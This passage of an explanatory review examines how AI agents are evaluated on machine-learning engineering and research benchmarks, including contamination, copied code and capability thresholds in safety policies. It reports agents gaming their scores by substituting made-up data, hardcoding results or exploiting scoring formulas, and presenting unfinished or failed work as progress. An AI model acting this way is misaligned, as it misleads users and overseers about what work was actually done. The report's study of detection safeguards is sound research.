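| Learn new image categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 30.75 ± 37.39 | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
| Split materials-science text into units for a language model (F1, %) | 14.08 ± 24.40 | 42.25 | 83.50 | 84.90 |
| Match images with text (recall, %) | 37.42 ± 24.00 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
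| Explain predictions about time series (CPD) | 0.329 ± 0.276 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reuse past experience in reinforcement learning (return) | 580 ± 585 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The ± values are standard deviations, which describe the spread of single runs, not standard errors. The average in the second row, 14.08, is misleading because no run scored near it. Only one of the three runs produced a result, 42.25, and the other two counted as zero.

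Averaged across the five tasks, the best run reached 76% of the withheld method's score, while the average run reached 39%. Even the best run scored below the baseline on four of the five tasks.

The agent's one success was on the time series task. It found a method different from the withheld one and scored 0.589, above both the baseline and the paper's own result. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this as beating the published solution. However, they used two versions of the metric, and on the other one the agent scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The 11.5% improvement they report is the average of a 31% gain on the first version and an 8% loss on the second.

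The 95% confidence interval for one success in 15 runs is 0.2% to 32%. It is calculated as if the runs were independent, but they covered only five tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

To find the cause of the failures, Garikaparthi and colleagues changed one condition at a time. They first gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve because the agent mostly retried things that had already failed. They then told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. On the image-category task, it implemented the idea correctly but still scored below the baseline. On the reinforcement learning task, its program never generated the data that the method depends on, and it scored 71 against the baseline's 3,395. These tests suggest that the agent had more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them.

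The agent's ideas were also very similar from run to run. In more than 20 runs on the image-category task, every method used the same basic approach. Extra attempts help less when they all test the same approach, which may be one reason success in repeated runs is so concentrated in certain tasks.

On ResearchGym, two commercial coding tools had 24 hours and $20 per task. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%, but none of their published scores appears to beat a baseline. All of these models date from 2025. Agents have since become much more consistent on MLE-bench, so a current agent would probably do better on ResearchGym too.

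### Whether the agent knows

The ResearchGym logs contain several cases in which an agent did not notice that it had failed. In one run, Claude Code started a training job that crashed, and the job's log stopped growing at 12:57. Over the next hours, the agent checked the log six times and noted that the time had not changed. It decided that the computer was probably slow to write the file, and was still waiting after ten in the evening.

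In another run, the GPT-5 agent wrote that its program was "in strong state" when its average return was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that such statements usually came after the agent had changed the code but before it had any results from the change. An agent running three jobs in parallel made the opposite mistake when it saw empty logs, concluded that the jobs had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

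These are only examples, and nobody counted how often such mistakes happen. The closest figure to a rate for the three main benchmarks comes from Huang and colleagues, who found made-up progress in 20% of Claude v1 runs on CIFAR-10. A failure that the agent reports wastes some of the user's time and money, but one that it presents as a success may end up in a product or a paper.

With little extra work, MLE-bench could measure how well agents judge their own results. At the end of each run, the agent would estimate its chance of having won a medal, and the tester would compare these estimates with the grades. An agent that estimates an 80% chance in each of 50 competitions should win about 40 medals. If it wins only 20, it is overconfident, even if its medal rate is higher than another agent's.

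### What a full reliability report would cost

A useful report on an agent's reliability would contain:

- the result of every run on every task, with pass@1, pass@k and pass^k calculated from them
- the share of runs without a gradable result, with computer faults and missing data listed separately from the agent's own failures
- the worst results as well as the best, compared with the baseline or the median
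- the agent's own estimate of its success in each run, next to the grade
- one interval for repeats of the same tasks and another for new tasks of the same kind
- the runs that a reviewer disqualified for cheating

Most of this requires no extra computing once the runs exist, but repeating the runs takes a lot. At 1,800 GPU-hours each, the 16 passes behind o1-preview's pass@8 took up to 28,800 GPU-hours, more than three years on a single GPU. They also used about 2 billion input tokens. At the A100 rental prices that Brilliantov and colleagues gave, $24 to $85 for 24 hours, 16 passes would cost between $29,000 and $102,000, excluding the language model. The same number of passes on MLE-bench Lite would take about 8,400 GPU-hours, but Lite leaves out all the harder competitions.

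Showing that an agent is reliable on a single competition takes even more runs. If it wins a medal in all three of its runs, its true chance of a medal could still be as low as 37%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Showing that the chance is at least 90%, at the same confidence level, would take 29 successes in a row, or 29 days on one GPU.

Testers can manage with fewer runs by pooling results across tasks. ScienceFlow's 158 medals in 162 attempts are good evidence that it rarely fails in competitions where it can win a medal, although three runs prove little about any one competition. A tester could run every competition three times and then use the remaining runs on those with mixed results, which for ScienceFlow would be only three or four competitions.

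More repeats do not help estimate how an agent would do on new problems. In the two invented patterns for o1-preview, even an unlimited number of passes would leave a standard error of about 3 or 4 percentage points, because there are only 75 competitions. Reducing that error requires more competitions, each of which someone has to prepare and check by hand.

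## Memorised solutions and rule-breaking

An agent that wins a medal in every run may still be a poor engineer. Its language model may have memorised the competition from its training data, which is called contamination. The agent may copy someone else's code. It may also raise its score without doing the intended task, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. Contamination breaks no rule and the agent's logs look normal, so a check for cheating will not detect it.

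### What GPT-4o remembered

Every competition in MLE-bench is public, and so are many of the winning solutions. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to look up solutions online or to fill in predictions from the language model's own knowledge. They made the second rule because, in early experiments, a version of GPT-4 could continue the data table of Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition after seeing its first few rows. But no rule can stop a model from using a strategy it remembers, so they also ran two tests for contamination.

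In the first experiment, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and tends to assign higher probabilities to text it saw in training. They took each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, in which winners typically explain their approach, and averaged the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. They found no correlation between this average and GPT-4o's score, scaled from the sample submission to the gold threshold. Familiarity could still have an effect that this comparison hides. If harder competitions attract more discussion, a model might know them better and still score worse on them.

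For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 task descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.4% ± 1.0 of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% ± 0.6 with the originals. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points. Recognising the competitions could therefore have added up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the score, without showing up in this test. They describe no changes to the data, so file or column names may have revealed some of the competitions.

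The MLE-bench paper concludes that contamination had little effect on its results. That seems reasonable for GPT-4o, but the researchers ran neither test on o1-preview, their best agent, and they "make no guarantees about future models". There was a hint in 2024 that models differ, as the researchers had to give up on testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because its interface kept blocking replies that it flagged as recitation.

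### Copied code and flagged logs

Chan and colleagues checked for copying with Dolos, a program for finding plagiarism in students' code. It ignores the names of variables and functions, breaks each file into overlapping sequences of 23 tokens, and calculates the share of sequences that two files have in common. The researchers compared every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition. A similarity above 60% disqualifies an attempt and sends it to a person for review, but no submission reached that level.

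The 60% threshold can miss an agent that copies part of a long notebook. If a short script contains 200 sequences, all taken from a notebook that has 2,000, the two files share 200 of 2,000 sequences, or 10%, although the agent copied its entire script. Brilliantov and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2026 and instead used containment, the share of the smaller file that also appears in the larger one, which is 100% in this example.

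A study by Malena's developers compared the agent's code with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions, using the similarity between human solutions as a baseline. A pair of Malena and human solutions counted as suspicious only if it exceeded 95% of human pairs in both containment and the length of its longest matching passage. None of the 924,750 pairs did. At the 99th percentile, containment was 2% between Malena's solutions and human ones, but 45% between human solutions, as people evidently reuse one another's code a lot.

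This is good evidence that Malena did not copy code, but a model that remembers which approach won can still write new code for it. Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a model with memorised solutions should do almost as well in a single reply as in a session where it can run code. The single replies did much worse, which counts against word-for-word recall. But an agent that remembered only the winning approach would still need to run code to make it work.

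Chan and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to check from the logs of the medal-winning runs whether the agent had written its predictions by hand, got help from another language model, or tried to reach data or code without permission. The model flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as handwritten. People reviewed the flags for all the agents and found that every one was a false alarm. Chan and colleagues published no estimate of how many violations the model missed.

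### Signs of contamination in 2026

Tests on other benchmarks suggest that GPT-4o's clean result doesn't hold for every newer model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four base models on 20 benchmarks, mostly of short questions and small programs. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test set, along with their official answers, none of which were in its input.

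ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs of contamination in agents. In an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts included grading rules that exist only in a benchmark's hidden tests, while none of its predecessor's did. In another test, small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%. GPT-4o's performance did not drop when its MLE-bench tasks were disguised. The comparison is loose, however, because the coding tasks were given new requirements as well as new wording, which may have made them harder.

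None of these tests used MLE-bench, so they don't show that its medal rates are too high. But models released at about the same time got very different results, so a developer who reports a medal rate for a new model needs to test that model for contamination.

### Newer competitions, and questions that need no data

Chan and colleagues suggested regularly updating MLE-bench with competitions too recent for models to have seen. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set partly along these lines. DSPredict-Hard has 54 competitions, the oldest from 2017 and several from 2024 and 2025. All still accept entries, so Kaggle can grade an agent on the original test set.

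GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting won medals in 4.8% of DSPredict-Hard competitions and 22.7% of those in MLE-bench Lite. No other model did better on DSPredict-Hard, and several won no medals there. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but difficulty may too, because Lite contains MLE-bench's easiest competitions and DSPredict-Hard leaves out introductory ones. A better test would compare one agent's results on equally difficult competitions from before and after its model's training cutoff. The medal rates are also out of date, because they come from 2025 models in a simple scaffold.

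A model may also get the right answer without doing the analysis. Nie and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks of questions about data files, but withheld the files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. If these are relative drops, agents kept more than half their accuracy on the last two. They may have remembered the answers, guessed them from knowledge of the subject, or picked the right options in multiple-choice questions.

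To remove such questions, Nie and colleagues gave each one to five strong models without the data and dropped it if at least three answered correctly. On QRData, the agents' accuracy then fell by up to about 21% in relative terms. Kaggle competitions are much less vulnerable to this shortcut, because nobody can guess thousands of predictions from a task description.

### When the benchmark becomes training material

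Developers increasingly train language models on tasks like those in MLE-bench, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned a skill or just the test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 MLE-bench competitions. They chose competitions in which the model could already produce a valid submission file, and trained a separate copy for each.

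In each round of training, the model wrote a batch of 128 solutions. A program ran them, and the benchmark's grader scored the valid ones on the held-out data. That score was the reward. A solution that failed completely got −10, and one that failed partway through got a little credit for each step it completed, such as loading the data. Training took one to three days per competition on eight GPUs.

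The paper reports that the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE on eight of the 12 competitions. In the published scores, it did better on eight and also led on a ninth, where Claude had no valid submission. It came first among all the models in the same table on seven.

This is an impressive result for a model with 3 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new competition. Its training rewards came from the same test labels as its final score, and the published figure is the best of 128 solutions according to those labels. AIDE, by contrast, had to choose its submission using validation scores. Yang and colleagues said openly that they aimed to find the best use of computing power on one given task, but this design contaminates the result as a benchmark score.

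Du and colleagues avoided this problem with MLExpert, another trained agent, by keeping overlapping competitions out of its training. Such an agent may well be better at Kaggle problems it has never seen. But the more Kaggle-style training it has had, the less its medal rate indicates about its ability in other kinds of engineering.

Training can also reinforce shortcuts. In a competition on the sentiment of tweets, Yang and colleagues found that their model had stopped using machine learning and instead wrote a program that searched for answers with the scoring formula, which MLE-bench's rules forbid. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run on software tasks in which agents recovered reference solutions that the developers had left within reach. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Reinforcement learning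 makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the developers removed the exposed solutions and protected the test files.

### DeltaML-Bench's gaming rates

*DeltaML-Bench*, released in August 2026, measures how often agents succeed at research tasks and how often they game them. Its developers started with about 380 machine learning papers published after January 2024 that had public code and data. Reviewers had 15 to 20 minutes per paper to install the code, find the data and start training on one GPU. They rejected anything that crashed or would take more than 24 hours to train, which left 48 tasks. More than half involve images or time series.

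In each task, the agent gets the paper, its code, the dataset and the published result, and succeeds if it improves on that result by any amount. It has one Nvidia H100 GPU. The developers tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, in two scaffolds. Modular, adapted from a scaffold by the evaluation group METR, lets the model call tools step by step. ARG, the developers' own scaffold, explores several solutions in parallel, keeps the promising ones and reviews failures before trying again. Each combination of model and scaffold had either four runs of up to six hours per task or two runs of up to 12 hours.

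| Model and scaffold | Success, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in the six-hour runs. Longer runs raised the rate further, but GPT-5 with ARG succeeded at least once on more tasks with four short runs (62.5%) than with two long ones (56.2%). For Claude, ARG helped in the short runs but made little difference in the long ones.

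Agents could game their scores partly because they supply the function that computes them. To catch this, the developers used one program to search the code for signs of invented results and another to look for evidence of real training, such as saved models and logs showing the error falling. A language model could also read the code. After each run, a language model graded the full log as a pass or a fail.

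The developers sorted 45 of the flagged runs by type, and some fell under more than one. In 23 runs, the agent replaced the real dataset with made-up data. In 15 it swapped the required model for a much simpler one, and in 12 it wrote the result directly into the code. In one run, a Claude agent spent more than four hours trying to get the original model to train, until even loading the standard software library failed. It then wrote a program that used made-up data, and reported a 59% improvement.

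*DeltaML-Bench* reports repeated technical failures in 89% of gaming runs, but gives no figure for honest runs, where such failures may be almost as common. It also reports that agents tended to start gaming after using 60% of their budget. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's runs in the Modular scaffold, which averaged only 1.2 hours of a six-hour budget and 1.6 hours of a 12-hour budget. These short averages also make it unlikely that extra working time caused the rise from 33.3% to 47.9%.

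The zeros for ARG cover 576 runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. Something in the scaffold may discourage gaming, but the developers did not test its parts separately. They also did not measure how often their audit was wrong, and it may have been worse at spotting problems in ARG's runs. On a news summarisation task, Claude with ARG improved the published score of 27.4 by an average of 110% in the 12-hour runs. Such a large gain in so little time may be genuine, but a shortcut that the audit missed could have produced the same score.

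The success rates may also include some gaming. On a task about finding faults in industrial products, all four of Claude's six-hour runs with Modular count as successes, but the audit flagged all four, and their average score is zero.

### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A grader the agent cannot change | Tampering with how the benchmark computes the score | Leaked or remembered answers; flaws in the metric |
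| Hidden test labels | Reading the answers directly; invented scores, if a separate program does the grading | Copies of the labels left in other files; labels the model remembers |
| Comparison with public code | Long copied passages | Small fragments, unless the measure allows for file size; remembered strategies |
| Review of logs | Forbidden actions, even unsuccessful ones | Anything the reviewer does not recognise; contamination |

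MLE-bench's separate grader and hidden labels would defeat most of the gaming seen in DeltaML-Bench. For example, an agent that trained on made-up data would get a bad score. MLGym also protects its grader, but it shows agents their test scores, which lets them tune their work to the test set without breaking any rules.

Hiding test labels protects a benchmark only if the agent can't find a copy of them. Brilliantov and colleagues list three MLE-bench competitions, on kidney tissue, phone locations and hand gestures, whose files still reveal test answers. Together they can account for up to four percentage points of the medal rate. Leaked labels have already affected two leaderboard entries, according to their developers.

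A trustworthy grader can miss a leak of test data into training. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) therefore treat tampering with the grader and using test data in training as separate problems in *RewardHackingAgents*. They compare the score an agent reports with one from a trusted program, which exposes a false score. They also record which files the agent opens. A model trained on the test labels really does score well on them, so only the file records would show the leak.

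Reviewing logs has become more reliable since 2024. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), automatic labels agreed with human judgment on 94% of flagged cases, whereas people had rejected every flag in MLE-bench's first review. The 94% figure doesn't account for cases the labels missed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers a way to find those by planting a known shortcut in each task's visible test data and removing it from a second, hidden set. An agent that relies on the shortcut should do much worse on the hidden set, whatever its logs look like.

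Reviewers also have to decide what counts as gaming. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every run and people checked each finding. They counted an attempt only if the agent's commands showed its purpose, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. They included attempts that the agent later reversed. *BaitBench* judges only the submitted solution, and counts a shortcut in it as reward hacking even if the agent arrived at the shortcut through ordinary optimisation. An agent that tried a shortcut and then dropped it would therefore raise the gaming rate in *OWE-Bench* but not in *BaitBench*.

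## What the scores say about real machine learning work

An agent that earns its score honestly still gets a lot of help from the people who set the task. In the invented leaf example, someone had already decided that naming trees from photographs was worth doing, collected and labelled the pictures, and chosen accuracy as the measure. The agent's job ended when it submitted its predictions. An engineer at a company that sells a plant-recognition app may have to do that preparation too, and then keep the app working when customers photograph species that weren't in the training data.

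MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and MLGym fix the problem statement, the data and the metric, and every task ends with a submission that nobody has to maintain. Other researchers have tested agents with one or more of these left open. The agents usually did worse, although many of the models in these tests are now outdated.

### Changes to a working system

Tran, Patel and colleagues at Oracle published *MLOps-Bench* in October 2026. It tests agents on machine learning operations, the work of supplying models with data, deploying them and monitoring them for faults. Its 212 tasks come from 31 public code repositories. An agent may have to make a program reject invalid records, warn when incoming data drift away from the training data, or block the release of a model that fails a quality check.

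Tran and colleagues used Claude to write the tasks. Each has a request, a correct solution, and a plausible but flawed solution, such as one with a check that never rejects anything. On average, three tests per task cover the new behaviour. The correct solution has to pass them all, and the flawed one has to fail at least one. Another four tests check that the rest of the program still works. The agent sees the request and the code but not the tests, and it completes a task only if its version passes every test.

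| Agent | Model | Tasks completed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Simple agent | GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Simple agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Simple agent | GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

Tran and colleagues interpret the gap between the last two columns as partial progress, but it may instead reflect tests that passed before the agents changed anything. Of the 1,299 tests in the evaluation tasks, 736 cover existing behaviour, which the original code should already pass. If it does, an agent that changed nothing would pass about 57% of the tests. Five of the six agents scored below that, so they must have broken code that worked before. Faulty imports, which can make a whole file of tests fail, were the main problem in 20% to 36% of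 failed tasks, depending on the agent. Codex's most common fault was code that ran but did the wrong thing.

The same model and coding tool, GPT-5.5 in Codex, won medals in 68.2% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions in Du and colleagues' tests. The difference between 68.2% and 31.2% does not measure how much harder production work is, because winning a medal and passing every test are different standards. Still, it would be a mistake to expect an agent with a high medal rate to be equally dependable in a company's code. Untidy code can win a Kaggle competition, but a change to a live system can cause a failure even if most of it is right.

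Engineers who reviewed samples of MLOps-Bench judged all 25 tasks they saw to be genuine operations work, and found that nine of ten sets of tests fully covered the request. But the tasks are probably more explicit and self-contained than most requests at a company. Each task covers one change, so the benchmark does not measure whether the agent's code would be easy to maintain a year later. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 were available by late 2026 and would probably complete more of the tasks.

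### Better settings and new methods

In full, the scale on which Nathani and colleagues placed MLGym at Level 1 runs as follows:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduce an existing paper |
| 1 | Improve on a baseline that is not the best known result |
| 2 | Match the best known result without having seen it |
| 3 | Invent a method that sets new records on several benchmarks and merits publication at a top conference |
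| 4 | Identify important questions and answer them in work that merits a best-paper award |
| 5 | Pursue a research programme for months or years, with discoveries on the scale of a Nobel or Turing prize |

An agent can reach Level 1 by adjusting one setting in a weak script or by redesigning the whole model. In 2025 the improvements on MLGym came mostly from better hyperparameters. Engineers have long had programs that search for hyperparameters automatically, so it would be useful to know whether an agent does this better than those programs.

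Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, made that comparison in July 2026. They took 30 experiments from published research code and let agents change only the settings. An agent sees the result of a baseline run, then has five tries. After each one it gets the scores and logs, and chooses the settings for the next. To save computing time, each try uses about 10% of the original training budget. The score for a task is

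score = (final result − baseline) / (published result − baseline)

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. If the baseline gets 80% accuracy, the published result is 90% and the agent's fifth try gets 84%, the score is 0.4.

| Method | Average score | Tasks where it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0% |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 45.6% |
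| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40.0% |

The last three are conventional tuning methods. Random search picks settings at random, while TPE and BOHB use earlier results to choose the next settings. The best agents did much better than all three, but the scoring rule favours the agents. Only the fifth try counts, so random search is scored on its last guess, whereas anyone using it in practice would keep the best of the five. If every method had been scored on its best result, with the baseline counted as one of the results, none could have scored below zero. Five tries are also very few for programs that learn from results, and these programs had no access to the logs or task descriptions that the agents could read.

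AgentHPOBench is good evidence that agents can pick sensible settings quickly, but not that they would beat a tuning program with hundreds of tries. The agents also seem to learn from their experiments. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of each try from Qwen3-32B, its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. Some agents scored lower on later tries, as Kimi-2.6 did on the fourth, but Claude and GPT-5.5 had their highest average scores on the fifth. With full training runs, Claude's score rose to 0.472, though it still failed to beat the baseline on seven of the 30 tasks.

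Tuning helps much less in *MLRC-Bench*, which scores agents by how much of the gap they close between a baseline and the best human entry. Its first version has seven problems from competitions at research conferences, such as merging several language models into one or making a model forget part of its training data. The researchers chose problems they thought would need a new method. They ran each agent eight times per problem and reported the best result.

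The best agent in the first tests, an experimental Gemini model in MLAgentBench's scaffold, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. It closed 43.1% on one problem, predicting rainfall from satellite data, and averaged 3.7% on the other six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 39.9% of the gap on recovering the hidden triggers of sabotaged language models, more than any other model in the same scaffold, but it did so badly on the forgetting problem that its average was −5.2%. Without the forgetting problem, the Gemini agent would have averaged 9.9% and Claude 9.7%, so Claude's failure on it accounts for almost all of the difference between them.

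These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher. But newer models have also had trouble with comparable tests. In ResearchGym, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one run out of 15. In MLS-Bench, the first solutions from Claude Opus 4.6 averaged well below the best human methods.

### Tasks without a fixed question or metric

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives agents even more freedom. Each of its 201 tasks is the topic of a workshop at a machine learning conference. The agent has to think of a research question, write a proposal, run experiments and produce a finished paper. Two language models grade the work.

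The papers were clearly written but often unreliable. On a scale of 1 to 10, those by the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 7.75 for clarity and 4.05 for soundness. Chen, Xiong and colleagues examined ten tasks more closely and found that in eight of them the coding agent, Claude Code with the same model, had based its results on made-up or placeholder data. The agent usually did this after its code had crashed or software was missing, and it did so even when told not to invent results.

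Ten experienced human reviewers also read the papers and noticed implausible numbers, such as a random method that scored 0.65 where chance would give about 0.5. The language models found more invented results than the human reviewers did, because the models checked the code and logs while the humans mostly read the papers. So a supervisor who reads only an agent's report could easily miss that the experiment never ran.

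With ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of invented results is 44% to 97%. The rate for current models may be very different, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. But slightly newer models gamed up to 48% of their runs in DeltaML-Bench, so the problem was not unique to that model. MLE-bench's separate grader protects its scores from invented results, but this also means that a medal rate doesn't show how truthfully the agent would report its own work.

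More recent models have also had trouble choosing metrics. The evaluation group METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On an open-ended research task, though, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion rested partly on judgement from other evidence, because METR had too few hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

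METR tested newer models in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills involved in AI research were becoming harder to measure. When the models were asked to design new tests for AI models, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a program can check, which is the kind all three main benchmarks use.

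### People and agents under the same conditions

MLE-bench's comparison with Kaggle entrants is uneven because people and agents had different tools, time and test data. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) made a more direct comparison by giving experts and agents the same tasks on the same kind of machine. Its seven tasks include making a small program run faster on a graphics chip, repairing a damaged language model, and planning an experiment on how performance grows with model size. Everyone starts with a working solution, between one and six Nvidia H100 chips, and a way to check their score.

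Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means matching a strong reference solution. The experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%. These figures suggest that the tasks were feasible but hard, and that eight hours was not always enough for a skilled person.

| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
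|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The total time can cover several separate attempts, of which only the best counts. For people, the 32-hour score is the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours. Agents could also divide their time into many short runs. They produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these solutions scored close to 0, but a few were very good, so agents benefit when only the best run counts. On the graphics-chip task, two agents each found a faster program than any of the nine experts who tried.

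Since then, agents have improved enormously on the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass-or-fail results from METR's published logs:

| Model | Share of runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |

A pass-or-fail score records only whether a run reached a threshold on the original scale. If the threshold is 0.7, a run that scores 0.1 fails, while runs that score 0.75 and 1.5 both pass, although one scored twice as high as the other. The list also averages over runs, while the 2024 comparison took the best of several. This is why o1-preview can have almost no passes on the list even though it was one of the agents that outscored experts at two hours.

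The 97.4% means that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always passed the threshold, so these seven tasks can do little to distinguish it from stronger models. It does not show how the model would compare with the best of four experts. The low figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out at about the same time, is harder to explain, but it may partly reflect different time limits or scaffolds.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have a narrower scope, clearer goals and faster feedback than real research. They also point out that agents cost far less than experts, so comparing the two over equal hours may understate what an agent can do for the same money.

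### Scores in safety policies

Several AI companies have promised stricter safeguards if their models become able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. To keep that promise, they need a way to tell when a model is getting close. Nathani and colleagues suggested using MLGym for this and said it might fit OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI used MLE-bench this way and reported the results in the 2024 system card for o1, the safety report published with the model.

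A failure is the most informative result for this purpose. If an agent cannot do a small, well-defined research task, it probably cannot run a research programme either, and the company has some evidence that its existing safeguards are enough. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test no longer provides that evidence. The forum post *wunan's shortform* reports that an Anthropic system card described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation, the point where scores can hardly rise further.

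Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the company's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff about their use of the models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. It also objected that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of it.

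A public benchmark that tests whether an agent can do the whole job would also miss how much the agent helps researchers who work with it. An agent may fail many tasks on its own and still save them a lot of time when they check its work and take over where it gets stuck.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of the effect itself. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

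METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

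The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

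MLE-bench's medal rate describes the work an agent did in the test, whereas the benchmark scores in METR's assessment describe the company's products. METR takes faster growth in those scores as a sign that the people and machines building the products are getting more done. This approach therefore covers all the ways AI might help, including ones that no benchmark tests. But the index consists of benchmark results, so if companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, research may appear to have sped up more than it has. And since the tasks mostly have clear answers, models may not be improving twice as fast at work that requires judgement even if the index grows twice as fast.

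The assessment also casts some doubt on Anthropic's earlier account. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 on one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

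### How far a benchmark score can carry the argument

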